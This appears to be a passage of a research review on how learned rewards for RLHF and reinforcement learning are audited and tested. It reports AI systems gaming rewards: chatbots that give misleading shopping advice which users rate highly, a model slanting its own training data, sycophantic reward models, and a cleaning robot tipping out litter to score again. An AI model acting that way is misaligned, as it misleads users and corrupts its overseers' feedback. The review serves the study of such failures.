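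Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing the conditions in which people judge text, which an audit of the text itself does not reveal. They hypothesize that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have not measured such an effect, and most of the evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers.

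Strain may bias the choices a machine learns from by making people more likely to pick comforting answers. Let f be the share of judgements that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer. The overall probability then rises by f × δ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, for illustration, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a lead of 0.12 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce that lead.

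Training can enlarge a learned preference for the comforting answer. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If λ is the strength of that penalty, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12 / λ), which is about 3.3 at λ = 0.1.

Checking whether raters agree with one another would not help if they all work for the same contractor and their choices change together. Their shared conditions would also make the data less informative than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. The proposed audit would involve checking for choices that drift during a session or after many distressing prompts, and for many raters changing at once when a contractor changes its policy. The most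 direct test requires records of what each rater had seen, which companies do not publish.

### Judging advice after its consequences

A developer can also give people better information before they answer. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the judge what a piece of advice led to before the judge rates it.

In the paper's main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see every feature. With ordinary feedback, she rates the conversation as soon as it ends. Her rating depends on how good she expects her purchase to be, which the chatbot has just influenced, so training on such ratings rewards optimistic advice even when it is false. With hindsight feedback, a simulator shows her whether the television meets her needs before she rates the conversation.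 The simulator works out the result without using the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. This is true even if the simulator makes mistakes, provided that they don't depend on what the chatbot told her.

During training, a large language model played the customer, the judge and the simulator, and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each task. Liang and colleagues scored each customer's decision as −1 if the item bought did not meet the customer's need and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the item was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training, while their decision scores fell below zero.

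The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 20 in each of ten shopping scenarios, and randomly assigned half of each group to each chatbot. People rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
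| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that mostly did not, but slightly higher for the misleading one. An A/B test that relied on quick reactions, as OpenAI's did in part, could have favoured the misleading chatbot.

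In the experiment, people were better off with the chatbot trained on hindsight. But a language model made the training judgements, so the experiment did not test whether real people's hindsight ratings would train a chatbot equally well. Whether a television has 8K resolution is also easy to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with effects over many stages would need a more elaborate method.

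Rare accidents are even harder to screen for. Suppose the passenger sees one simulated outcome each time she compares a rolling stop with a full stop at the hedge. In 95 cases out of 100, rolling saves three seconds and she prefers it. In the other five it causes a collision and she prefers stopping. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts rolling ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 points ahead, but by her own values, which subtract 100 points for a collision, it is 2 points worse. Each comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much, so a collision counts no more than three saved seconds. To give collisions their proper weight, she would have to judge the results of many crossings together or see the accident rate.

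### Where screening fails

Without such information, the passenger at the hedge passes every consistency test, because she underestimates the risk in the same way each time. Preference reversals also go unnoticed unless someone asks for both a choice and a price. If a developer removes the inconsistent answers and keeps the consistent mistakes, those mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining answers.

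Screening can also remove views that are unusual but sincere. Developers often discard questions on which raters disagree, or treat the disagreement as noise. Li and colleagues found that some of this disagreement is related to people's experience and background. Participants who had encountered more abuse online rated requests as more harmful, while those who were more educated, male or liberal rated them as less harmful. Such traits explained only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent in combination, partly because the requests differed so much. But a developer who drops dissenting raters may lose people who recognise a harm because they have experienced it.

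Testing whether people agree with themselves is fairer than testing whether they agree with others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a filter on inconsistency should not remove mainly people from one social group. It could still remove mainly people with one opinion, because the raters it removed from PluriHarms were the more permissive half. Removing them improves the data if they were careless, but if they had thought about the requests and found them acceptable, the developer has taken a side on how cautious a chatbot should be, possibly without noticing.

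Good choices can also teach the wrong lesson if the options are flawed. In RLHF, the model in training usually writes the answers that people compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this gives the model influence over its own training data. If its better answers also tend to carry a slant, such as praise for a brand or a political message, raters who pick the better answers also pick the slanted ones. The data doesn't record why they chose an answer, so the reward model can learn to favour the slant as well as the quality.

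Hahm and colleagues deliberately built models with this pattern and found that RLHF strengthened the slant, even though the judges did not favor the slant itself. The slant did not grow when answers with and without it were about equally good. A developer can therefore look for the problem by comparing the quality of the two kinds of answer before asking anyone to choose between them. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust did not fully solve the problem without making the answers worse. The experiments do not show how often a model would develop such a pattern in ordinary training.

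## How can a learned reward be examined before it is used?

Screening removes careless answers but keeps consistent mistakes, and the reward fitted to the remaining answers may have its own faults. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a car that learns from a human driver. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the fitted reward may give points for braking while the light is on. That reward would match the recorded driving well, but a car trained on it would probably be unsafe.

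Michaud and colleagues think such faults may be easier to find in the reward than in the finished policy. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he knows where the car will end up. Similarly, a system's aim may stay fairly simple while its methods become too complicated to follow.

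### A driving test for rewards

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of driving test, a short list of questions that shows whether any given robot would act as a particular person wants. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward, by the person's own values, that any policy can expect from state s, and let V(s) be what the robot's policy can expect. The policy is aligned to within ε if

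V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

and exactly aligned if ε is 0.

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the robot's reward can differ from the person's. If the robot always maximises its own reward, it is exactly aligned when every policy that is best under its reward is also best under hers. Brown and colleagues call the rewards that meet this condition the aligned reward set. A reward of zero everywhere is not in the set, because it makes every policy optimal, including those that crash.

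Suppose a full stop costs 2 seconds, and the passenger gives 3 points for a full stop and 1 point for each second saved. She would rather stop, because 3 is more than 2. She would also take the quicker of two routes that are otherwise identical. A car will make both of these choices if its own weights satisfy

weight on stopping > 2 × weight on time

weight on time > 0

The tester can therefore check the car's learned reward with just two comparisons, finding out whether it ranks a full stop above a rolling stop that saves 2 seconds and whether it ranks the quicker route above the slower one.

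| Car's weights (stopping, time) | Full stop ranked higher? | Quicker route ranked higher? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | Yes (3 against 2) | Yes | Pass |
| 10, 1 | Yes (10 against 2) | Yes | Pass |
| 1.5, 1 | No (1.5 against 2) | Yes | Fail |
| 3, −1 | Yes (3 against −2) | No | Fail |
| 0, 0 | Tie | Tie | Fail |

The test is short because it only checks which side of each of two lines the weights fall on, without measuring the weights themselves. With more features, each comparison between a best action and a worse one adds another inequality. Many of these inequalities follow from the others, and a standard calculation can find and remove them.

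Passing the test shows that a car fits the passenger's values only in the environment the questions cover. On a steep hill, where a full stop adds 4 seconds, the passenger would roll, but the car with weights of 10 and 1 would still stop. A tester who knows about the hill can add a question about it, and then only cars that value stopping at between 2 and 4 seconds will pass. Brown and colleagues suggest combining tests in this way when the tester knows all the environments in advance. The test also checks only for agreement with the person's values, whatever they are, so if the passenger's weights were 1.5 and 1, only cars that roll would pass.

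They also prove that a tester who could build any environment would need only two to check the robot's reward, however many others the robot will work in, provided the states and the person's reward stay the same. In both, the robot can stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads to either the person's favourite state or her least favourite. Suppose she rates a state at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot with nearly the same values will stay if the gamble has a 65 per cent chance of reaching her favourite state, and will gamble if the chance is 75 per cent. If the robot chooses correctly in every state, its whole reward must be close to hers. But the tester needs the robot's complete policy in both environments, and such environments can't be built for a task like driving, because a car can't jump from anywhere on a road to the best or worst possible outcome.

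### Results on grids and simulated roads

One of the small test worlds is an island where the agent gains 50 points at the goal, loses 1 on each white square and loses 50 on each water square. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot that maximises a reward based on the same three colours. The robot must rank reaching the goal above wandering over white squares, and white squares above water. On a range of random grids, each with 50 misaligned agents to detect, tests that used the robot's weights or its comparisons made no mistakes.

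If the tester can only watch what the robot does, an exact test is impossible, because a robot that chooses the right action once may choose a different one the next time it is in the same state. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking the most revealing states to watch. The best was almost always right, but it occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

These grid tests require the person to write down her reward, which a passenger can't do. For a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues therefore built the test from a person's choices between pairs of drives. They removed questions that repeated others or compared two almost equally good drives, and used the rest as the test. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them had only six of the original 100 questions.

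With real human choices, accuracy reached 72 per cent at best, on a set of rewards chosen so that guessing would score about 50. The researchers made these choices themselves. They counted a reward as aligned if the drive it produced looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that this can miss faults in situations that a reasonable drive rarely reaches. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a test written from an ordinary passenger's choices would work.

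### Marking the reward's explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, object that this kind of test covers only situations like those in the training data. Their example is a car that learns from drives in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for people, for people accompanied by dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The driver intended the reward for stopping for people or dogs, but comparing recorded drives can't distinguish it from the others.

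Their method uses explanations to choose between such rewards:

1. An algorithm uses ranked drives to estimate how probable each possible reward is.
2. The tester picks a recorded situation. The software takes the most probable reward and shows its score there, along with how much each feature contributed.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. If she rejects it, she either supplies the correct contributions or, more realistically, compares it with the explanation from another reward that fits the drives and picks the better one.
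4. The software rules out rewards whose explanations conflict with her answers, then repeats the test with the most probable reward that remains.

A later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), gives sample figures for the dog example: 0.25 for a pedestrian, 0.15 for dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The tester asked only about a dog with its owner, but she can see from the low figure for dogs that the car may not stop for a dog on its own.

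In the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features and the explanations are random, each choice between two explanations halves the range of possible rewards on average. Removing x per cent of them then takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices, so seven are enough to remove 99 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not be random in this way, and their experiments used 64 choices for simple rewards and 256 for neural networks.

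They tried the method on five simulated tasks, each with a trap in the training data. The table shows the average true reward that policies earned in new test situations.

| Task | Trap in the training data | Ranked drives or paths only | With marked explanations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs | Dogs always appear with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
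| Avoiding lava | There is no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Planning a route | Roads with a good phone signal also have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | Coins and enemies never change colour | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

The simple learned rewards stopped getting better at ranking new examples after 128 ranked examples, and the neural networks stopped after 1,024. More data of the same kind did not help because it contained nothing about the new situations.

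The type of explanation mattered a great deal. The results above come from explanations that show whether each feature raises or lowers the score, whereas saliency maps show only how strongly a feature affects it. In the dog task, saliency maps correctly identified dogs as important but did not show whether the car should stop for them. The average reward fell to −15.6, much worse than with no explanations, so someone who approved the learned reward because dogs stood out on the map would have approved a dangerous car.

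All five tasks are small simulations, and Mahmud and colleagues report no trial with human testers. A human tester would have to notice that 0.15 is too low for dogs, which is harder than picking which of two drives looks better.

### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers a simpler approach, the list of eight sanity checks that Abouelazm and colleagues doubted was practical. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

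| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe hints | The reward gives points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and not only for results |
| 2. Order of preference | It scores one drive above another that people agree is better |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | It accepts a higher chance of a crash than people do |
| 4. Loopholes | A policy earns points by behaving badly, for example by driving in circles to collect points for progress |
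| 5. Missing results | Something that matters, such as the passenger's comfort, has no effect on the score |
| 6. Double counting | Two parts of the reward measure the same thing, such as crash damage and repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until one particular learning algorithm drove well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The designer has not written down the whole reward or task |

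Knox and colleagues applied the list to 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Nine of those ten gave enough detail to calculate the score of a whole trip.

One test of the rewards' order of preference compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. For example, a reward that gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 100 for a crash will rank the crash above staying parked on any trip longer than 200 metres.

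Passing that check is not enough. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These scores are in the right order, but they also determine how much risk the reward accepts. If p is the probability of success at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked, then

0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−50)

which gives p = 5/6. Under this reward, driving is worthwhile as long as no more than one trip in six ends in a crash. If each successful trip is 10 km and each crash happens halfway, that means one crash every 55 km.

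Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine rewards and compared the results with American crash statistics. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers have. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

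Designers may be so lenient because a policy crashes often early in training, and if each crash carries a realistic penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to the right level as the driving improves. Designers more commonly use trial and error. Eight of the publications describe how their rewards were designed, and in all eight the designers adjusted the reward until the car drove satisfactorily.

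Engineers wrote these rewards by hand, but Knox and colleagues say the checks can also partly evaluate learned rewards. Rewards learned from comparisons need particular care. If all the clips are the same length, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points per second doesn't change the differences between their scores, so the passenger's choices can't determine that number. But the number matters when trips differ in length. A large enough deduction per second makes a crash that ends the trip early outscore a safe arrival. Testing the reward only on the original clips would not reveal this problem.

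### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

The check on the order of preference gives a yes or a no for each pair of drives. The trajectory alignment coefficient, the ranking metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combines many pairs into one number:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a completely reversed ranking.

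With the same scores of 10, 0 and −50, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a successful trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would presumably rather stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble make six pairs, and the reward orders five of them correctly, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

When there are no ties, the coefficient is accuracy on another scale (σ = 2 × accuracy − 1). Like held-out accuracy, it therefore can't correct a person's mistakes. Its main addition is the advice that comes with it about which comparisons to use. The researchers recommend a varied set of whole trips, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards, because similar trips can hide faults. In their test game, 12 well-chosen examples gave nearly the same results as 1,200.

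In the study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for this game, in which an agent has to find food and water. They were shown an expert's ranking of 12 examples. Without the coefficient, they picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they were right 93 per cent of the time. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so it was never mistaken, and the study did not count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

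Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners the harder task of adjusting the eight weights in the reward for a game about landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent if not. These averages are very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). The work was also slow, and even practitioners who saw the coefficient made 44 adjustments on average.

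Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In a realistic racing game, this captured different driving styles better than the usual training did. But after such training, a high coefficient on the same comparisons is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good, so the engineer needs new comparisons to check it.

### Testing reward models for bias

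A reward model for chatbot answers has no short list of weights to inspect, but a tester can write two answers that differ only in something that shouldn't matter and see whether their scores differ. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five publicly available reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark.

One test for length bias used school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. The length of a correct answer should not affect how often it scores above the wrong one. The oldest reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favoured short answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

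All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. They even scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were stated with some doubt, which rewards a chatbot for sounding certain when it is mistaken. The order of the options also affected the scores.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took only the questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. OpenAI could have tested its thumbs signal in much the same way.

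The models' scores also depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, doubt and position by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity, but this did not work well for sycophancy or style.

Most of these tests need questions with known answers. If a user asks whether to leave a job, a tester can't easily write two answers that are equally right and differ only in how much they agree with the user. The tests also find only the biases that testers thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to widen the search by training a model to explain a reward model's scores, using how those scores change when the answers change. Researchers can then look for possible biases in the explanations.

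### Reading a reward model's internal features

Some researchers examine the network's internal workings. The last step in a typical reward model multiplies its internal activity by a fixed set of weights to produce a single score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses those weights to measure how much each part of the network raises or lowers the score. Its developers tried it on two reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each.

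Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched a reward model for features related to safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the reward model's activity down into 16,384 features, only a few of which were active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. They looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers in safety data, had the language model GPT-4o rate how relevant those features were to safety, and kept the 32 rated highest. The feature at the top of the list responded to text that contained or promoted harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

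GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time on a sample of 500 features. This agreement supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the reward model weights the features sensibly. The search also relies on differences in the reward model's activity, so it can't find a danger that the model doesn't respond to.

Early experiments by Michaud and colleagues show how hard it is to infer behaviour from a reward's inner workings. They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal in one of two corners. A saliency map suggested that the network was using the wrong information. They guessed that it predicted 1 point whenever no goal was visible, which worked in training because the agent covers the goal on arrival. Tests on artificial images supported this guess. The network still predicted about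 1 point when the goal was removed, and it predicted about 0 when the agent reached one goal while another remained in the other corner.

Despite this apparently serious fault, policies trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals, because the agent still had a reason to cover a goal. Michaud and colleagues conclude that such tools can show when a score will change but not whether behaviour will change. Good results in those two worlds would not guarantee good results elsewhere. In a world with an object that made every goal disappear, an agent trained on the faulty reward would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

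They also warn against relying on a simplified copy of the reward. Earlier researchers had explained rewards by fitting decision trees, which are sets of simple yes-or-no rules, to the scores the rewards gave. The real reward may have dangerous faults that the copy lacks, so someone who finds nothing wrong with the rules may trust the real reward even though nobody has examined it.

### What the tester has to assume

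Tests based on a person's values assume that she knows her values and can apply them correctly. The passenger at the hedge underestimates the risk of a collision, so she would say that the car should roll there. A car that shared her values but estimated the risk correctly would stop and fail her test, while one that gave collisions half the weight she does would roll and pass.

The person and the machine also need to describe the world in the same terms. Brown and colleagues call this their biggest assumption. If a car's reward has no input for cyclists, they can't appear in an explanation of its scores. Brown and colleagues argue that a neural network can supply complicated features, that newer methods let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person wants, and that even an approximate match may make a test useful. Their pilot study gives this limited support.

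Testing a reward shows how a machine will behave only if the machine acts on that reward. Brown and colleagues assume a robot that always chooses the best action under the reward it reports. A trained policy may choose worse actions, or may have learned habits that happened to score well in training. A chatbot is a separate network from the reward model used to train it, so a reward model that passes every bias test can still produce a chatbot with faults. Testers can avoid this assumption by watching the machine's actions, but they then lose the proof that made the short list of questions attractive.

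## How can a learned reward be tested against its environment?

The best-scoring policy depends on both the reward and the environment, so a small change in the environment can make a sensible reward produce bad behaviour.

### One reward in two rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot has learned a reward of 1 point for each item of litter it puts in the bin. There are 5 items on the floor, the robot has 20 steps, and binning an item takes one step. If the robot can't take items back out of the bin, it can earn at most 5 points, and it must clear the floor to earn them all.

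Now replace the bin with one that the robot can empty onto the floor in a single step. The robot can bin all 5 items, tip them out and start again. In 20 steps it can empty the bin three times and spend the other 17 steps binning, for a total of 17 points (5 + 5 + 5 + 2), with 3 items left on the floor. (It could also score 17 by emptying the bin early once and finishing with a clean floor. But if later points count slightly less, as they usually do, the plan that leaves a mess scores higher.)

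The reward is the same in both rooms. One way to fix it is to subtract 1 point for each item the robot tips out. The total then equals the number of items in the bin at the end, so emptying the bin gains nothing. In the room with the sealed bin, each policy earns the same total under the original reward as under the repaired one, so a tester who only watches robots in that room can't tell which reward they have learned.

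Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a similar problem with three places. A user likes A best, then B, then C, but the machine has learned the order A, C, B. It correctly goes to A while A is reachable, but when A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the place the user likes least.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A tester who already has a trusted reward can compare the learned one with it directly. Subtracting their scores would not work, because doubling every score in a reward changes the numbers but not the best policy. Two rewards with very small scores can also be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

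Gleave and colleagues propose a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences that never change the best policy in any environment. Scale is one of these. Another is potential shaping, which adds this amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. For example, an engineer might give the litter robot 1 point for each metre it moves towards the bin and subtract 1 for each metre it moves back. Ignoring the discount, the points from a round trip add up to zero, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

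The calculation has three steps:

1. The tester collects a broad sample of moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. For each move, software adjusts both rewards' scores by the average reward for leaving the state where the move starts and the average for leaving the state where it ends. Any potential shaping cancels out.
3. It calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores and converts it into a distance:

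D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted scores match perfectly apart from scale, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, meaning the loss under the trusted reward from using the policy that is best under the learned one:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

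Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the trusted reward's scores, and K is larger when the sample contains too few of the moves that the two best policies make. The limit applies even in untested environments, as long as the sample covers the moves that matter there, but it can be very loose. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, an evenly spread sample guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. With γ at 0.99, the regret could then be as much as 64 million times ‖R‖ × D, so the limit is useful only if the distance D is tiny. Gleave and colleagues found that the distance also predicted how well trained policies did in their experiments, which is better evidence that it is useful in practice.

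### Why the environment has to come back in

EPIC is designed to ignore which moves are possible, since a move that is impossible now, such as emptying the bin, may be possible after deployment. This causes problems with learned rewards, which have no sensible scores for moves that never occurred in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward will give that move an arbitrary score, which EPIC will include in its averages.

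An alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to pick moves that are possible, or nearly so. In one experiment, researchers compared two learned rewards for a simulated robot arm with the true reward, then trained a policy on each.

| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True reward earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From numerical scores | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
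| From comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranked the worse reward as closer to the true one, while DARD ranked the rewards correctly. However, DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same after the test. It is also sensitive to noise where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) go further and ignore every difference that doesn't affect how policies rank in a given environment. Suppose the litter robot throws an item at the bin and hits it half the time. A reward of 2 points for each hit and one of 1 point for each throw average the same, so they rank policies identically. If the robot's aim improves, they no longer do. Whether such a difference matters therefore depends on the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action leads to.

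A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance between the original litter reward and the repaired one is zero with the sealed bin and above zero with the bin that empties. The tester therefore has to measure the distance in the environment where the robot will work, or in a good simulation of it.

Skalse and colleagues also prove limits in both directions. Let J(π) be the total that policy π can expect under the trusted reward, and let the range be the difference between the best and worst possible totals. If the learned reward scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss from switching to π₂ is

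J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × range × distance

where U is a constant. There is also always some switch of this kind that loses at least L × range × distance, where L is another constant, above zero. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a STARC measure. On a simulated robot arm, where the distance had to be estimated from samples, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 when it should have been zero. The estimates still put the four rewards tested in the expected order, so they were useful for ranking, but a guarantee calculated from them would not have been reliable.

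Missing data is another practical problem. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but a robot that can step only to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a distance that works better when data on many moves is missing. They also object that STARC measures require calculating how well a policy does from each state, which can take nearly as much computing as the training that reward distances were meant to avoid.

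The main limit of all these distances is that they require a trusted reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since a result that many methods reach is more likely to be right. This could expose a fluke in one training run. But ten reward models fitted to the choices of the passenger at the hedge, who underestimates the risk of a collision, would probably form a cluster because they all share her mistake.

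### Training a fresh policy

A person can also judge a learned reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it, without a trusted reward for comparison. In RLHF, researchers mostly report the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that good behaviour from that policy does not guarantee a sound reward, because the same reward may fail to train a new policy from scratch. They therefore freeze the finished reward, train a new policy on it, and check whether the new policy behaves as well as the original.

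In one test by McKinney and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot learned to run from computer-generated comparisons. They increased the original policy's total training from 1 million steps to as many as 8 million by training it longer between rounds of comparisons. The original policy ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward ran worse. With the most training, nearly all the comparisons showed good running. The researchers think the reward model therefore had little basis for scoring the clumsy movements of an untrained policy.

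They found a clearer cause in a world with two rooms, where an agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policy seldom entered the other room, and therefore few comparisons covered it. A single neural network could score some places there higher than anywhere in the rewarded room. Some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging the scores of five networks removed these failures but hardly affected the original policy, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the problem or shown that averaging fixed it.

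Both environments were simple, and the researchers knew the true reward. With a real passenger's preferences, someone would have to watch the newly trained policy and judge it. The environment used for retraining matters as much as the retraining itself. A new litter robot trained with the sealed bin would clear the floor just as the old one did, and only training with the other bin would expose the problem.

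### Does accuracy predict trained behaviour?

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so developers want a cheap test that predicts the result. Many use benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model gives the highest score to the right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most of its tests, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

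Malik and colleagues then checked how well the benchmark predicted two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The second use was reinforcement learning, tested with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they had been built from a different language model than the one being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it.

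Best-of-N sampling is probably easier to predict than reinforcement learning because it leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Past a certain point, the learned reward may keep rising while the quality of the behaviour falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

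A high score can be misleading simply because the behaviour was selected for it. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good, and a reward model scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest-scoring behaviour will look about 2.5 points better than it is, or nearly 4 points better if there are 10,000 behaviours. Training favours the behaviours that the reward model overrates most, but held-out accuracy reflects how often the model is wrong on typical comparisons.

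*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. The reward models were language models that judged which of two short stories was better. Some wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 points on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins and losses. A gap of that size usually means winning about two comparisons in three.

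Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge was 79.2 per cent accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The results also showed over-optimisation, with one policy trained by a reasoning judge peaking at 803 points and falling to 501 by the end. A policy trained by a language model with no special training as a judge finished at 542.

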